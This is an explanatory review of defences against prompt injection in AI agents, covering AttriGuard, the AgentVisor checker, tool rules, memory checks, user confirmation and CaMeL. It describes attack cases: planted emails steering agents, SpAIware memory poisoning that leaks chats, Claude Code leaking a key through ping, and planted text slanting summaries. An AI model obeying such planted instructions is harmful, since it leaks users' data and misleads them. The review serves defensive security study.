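AttriGuard tests whether an action depends on commands in outside text. He and colleagues express this as the difference between two logarithms:

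control effect = log p(action with the original text) − log p(action with weakened text)

Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of forwarding the tax documents after reading the planted email, and a 1% chance after reading a version with weaker commands. The control effect is then ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. If the user had asked the agent to send the documents to the accountant, both probabilities would be high and the effect would be close to zero.

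Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard repeats the step with a rewritten version of the text. It turns anything resembling a tool call into an ordinary sentence and replaces direct orders with descriptions of those orders. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, AttriGuard blocks the original action and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

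None of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. Without an attack, task completion fell from 59.8% to 54.3% with Llama 3.3 70B and rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it isn't obvious why the defence would cause this gain. Tasks took about three times as long with the defence. In a smaller test, giving the agent only the rewritten text also stopped the attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks because rewriting removed some details it needed.

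The adaptive attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in four of 61 cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). AttriGuard did much better than the filters, although with so few cases the true rate for Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. All the successful attacks made the agent visit a particular website. AttriGuard weakens commands, so it is least effective against attacks that don't need one. In these cases, the planted text only had to mention that the site had more information, and an agent might reasonably look there without being told to.

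*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check the assistant's proposed actions without showing it the outside text. This checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed action and a short record of earlier actions. It decides whether the assistant's role permits the tool, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If the action fails any of these checks, the checker explains why and the assistant gets one chance to correct it.

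With GPT-4o, the most effective of seven fixed attacks succeeded in 45.1% of AgentDojo cases without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85% of tasks with or without AgentVisor, but took about 1.4 times as long with it. When Ying and colleagues blocked bad actions without letting the agent correct its mistake, it finished only 13% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 67% when it could try again.

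The adaptive test of AgentVisor was narrow. It used planted text that told the checker to skip its security check, and the attack failed. The test did not include attacks that software improves over many attempts, which is how He and colleagues defeated the filters. AgentVisor's 0.7% is therefore not evidence that it is safer than AttriGuard. The record of earlier actions also includes short summaries of what the tools returned, which might let an attacker influence the checker.

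Developers can also set fixed limits on tools and destinations. Gavish describes a central set of rules at Google that removes unsafe web addresses and controls which tools an assistant may use in sequence. Staff can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model, which helps when someone reports a new attack. But a list of approved destinations doesn't stop attacks relayed through a service on the list, as happened to Copilot with SharePoint, Teams and Bing.

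### Checking what enters memory

An assistant can check a memory when saving or loading it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) discuss SpAIware in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. In this attack, a hostile website or document planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker through the address of an invisible image. They argue that ChatGPT treats memory as a trusted record of the user's preferences, so outside content should not have been able to change it.

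A developer could enforce this by saving only what the user has typed. A less strict method would label each memory with its source, so that in later sessions the assistant treats a stranger's text as information, not as an instruction. The label would have to stay attached when software merges or copies memories, because poisoned memories multiplied in the MemoryDojo simulations.

Christodorescu and colleagues set out the principle but don't measure how well such checks work. The closest evidence comes from Dash and colleagues, who found that planted text had less effect on an agent that searched its memory than on one that loaded all of it, but that comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a retrieval check. A test of a strict rule about what to save would also need to measure how much less useful the assistant becomes. For example, an assistant that saved only the user's own words couldn't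 remember a flight time from an airline's email.

### Asking the user to confirm

Atlas is designed to ask the user before some important actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI advises users to check both the action and the information it would share. If every harmful action triggers such a request, the share of attacks that succeed is

s × a

where s is the share that make the assistant propose the action and a is the share of those proposals that the user approves. If 5% of attacks reach this stage and users approve 40% of the requests, 2% succeed. Someone who approves everything gets no protection.

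OpenAI and Gavish don't measure how well human approval works as a defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test doesn't either, because although the user required approval for outside messages, no people took part in the test to decide whether to give it.

People may approve a request they don't understand, and developers may fail to require approval for a dangerous action. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example of the second problem. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Planted text made Claude Code read a secret key and include it in the address it pinged. Looking up that address delivered the key to the attacker.

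### Why isolation does not protect a summary

If the inbox assistant uses CaMeL and the user asks it to compare the roofing quotes, the program retrieves the emails, has the second model summarise them and shows the user the result. One firm's planted paragraph can't add a step to the program, but it can still make the second model leave out the cheaper quote. The summary is then misleading, even though the assistant called the right tools in the right order and replied to the right person.

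Stronger separation wouldn't solve this, because a summary that the emails couldn't influence would be useless. Checks on tool calls don't help either, because the misleading text is in the reply. He et al. explicitly exclude attacks that only change the assistant's text, such as one that biases its review of a research paper. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces a system for limiting what agents can do on websites, but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form text inside a permitted request.

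Context theft and manipulation of the user need different defences. A developer can limit theft by closing or restricting the channels through which data can leave, without knowing whether an email is honest. Protecting the user from manipulation requires checking the assistant's answer. For example, if the assistant summarises price quotes from emails, it could list every quote with a link to the original email, or a separate program could extract the prices and confirm that none is missing. An interface that highlights manipulative tactics might help when an assistant argues for something, but it would not reveal a missing quote. AgentDojo scores attacks by whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, so a system could resist every attack in the benchmark and still produce slanted summaries.

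### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI and Google expect to reduce prompt injection but not eliminate it. OpenAI thinks that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It says the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google combines trained models, filters, fixed rules and confirmation requests, and updates them as people find new attacks. Gavish also writes that this isn't a problem engineers can solve once and then leave.

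Christodorescu and colleagues agree that determined attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model's judgement. They conclude that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security in the software around it, as an operating system does with third-party programs. They examined eleven attacks on real products and found that all broke the principle that private data should not flow to untrusted places. This supports the idea that better controls could have prevented many of the attacks, but they analysed the attacks afterwards and did not build or test the controls.

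*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also favours rules that hold even when an attacker has manipulated the model, but accepts that defences inside the model are useful. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that neither kind of defence can replace the other. Training helps a model recognise harmful goals, but even a well-trained model may mistake a stranger's text for the user's command. Permissions limit which tools the model can use, but don't establish whether a permitted action suits the task.

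The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Google already uses some fixed rules, and those who favour guarantees by design don't claim to make models immune to deception. They disagree mainly about what should protect the user when the model fails. For private data, the tests support using controls outside the model, since the trained model and the filters did much worse once the attacker could adapt. CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee, but it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. It stops planted text from adding new actions to the plan, but the text can still influence the data and choices within it.

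Such a guarantee also depends on someone writing the right rules. If a user asks an assistant to "deal with the roofing quotes", it is unclear whether the assistant may reply to the firms, share the user's address or pay a deposit. Rules might block what the user wanted if they are too strict, or allow the attack if they are too loose. Christodorescu and colleagues regard turning ordinary requests into precise, enforceable rules as an open research problem.
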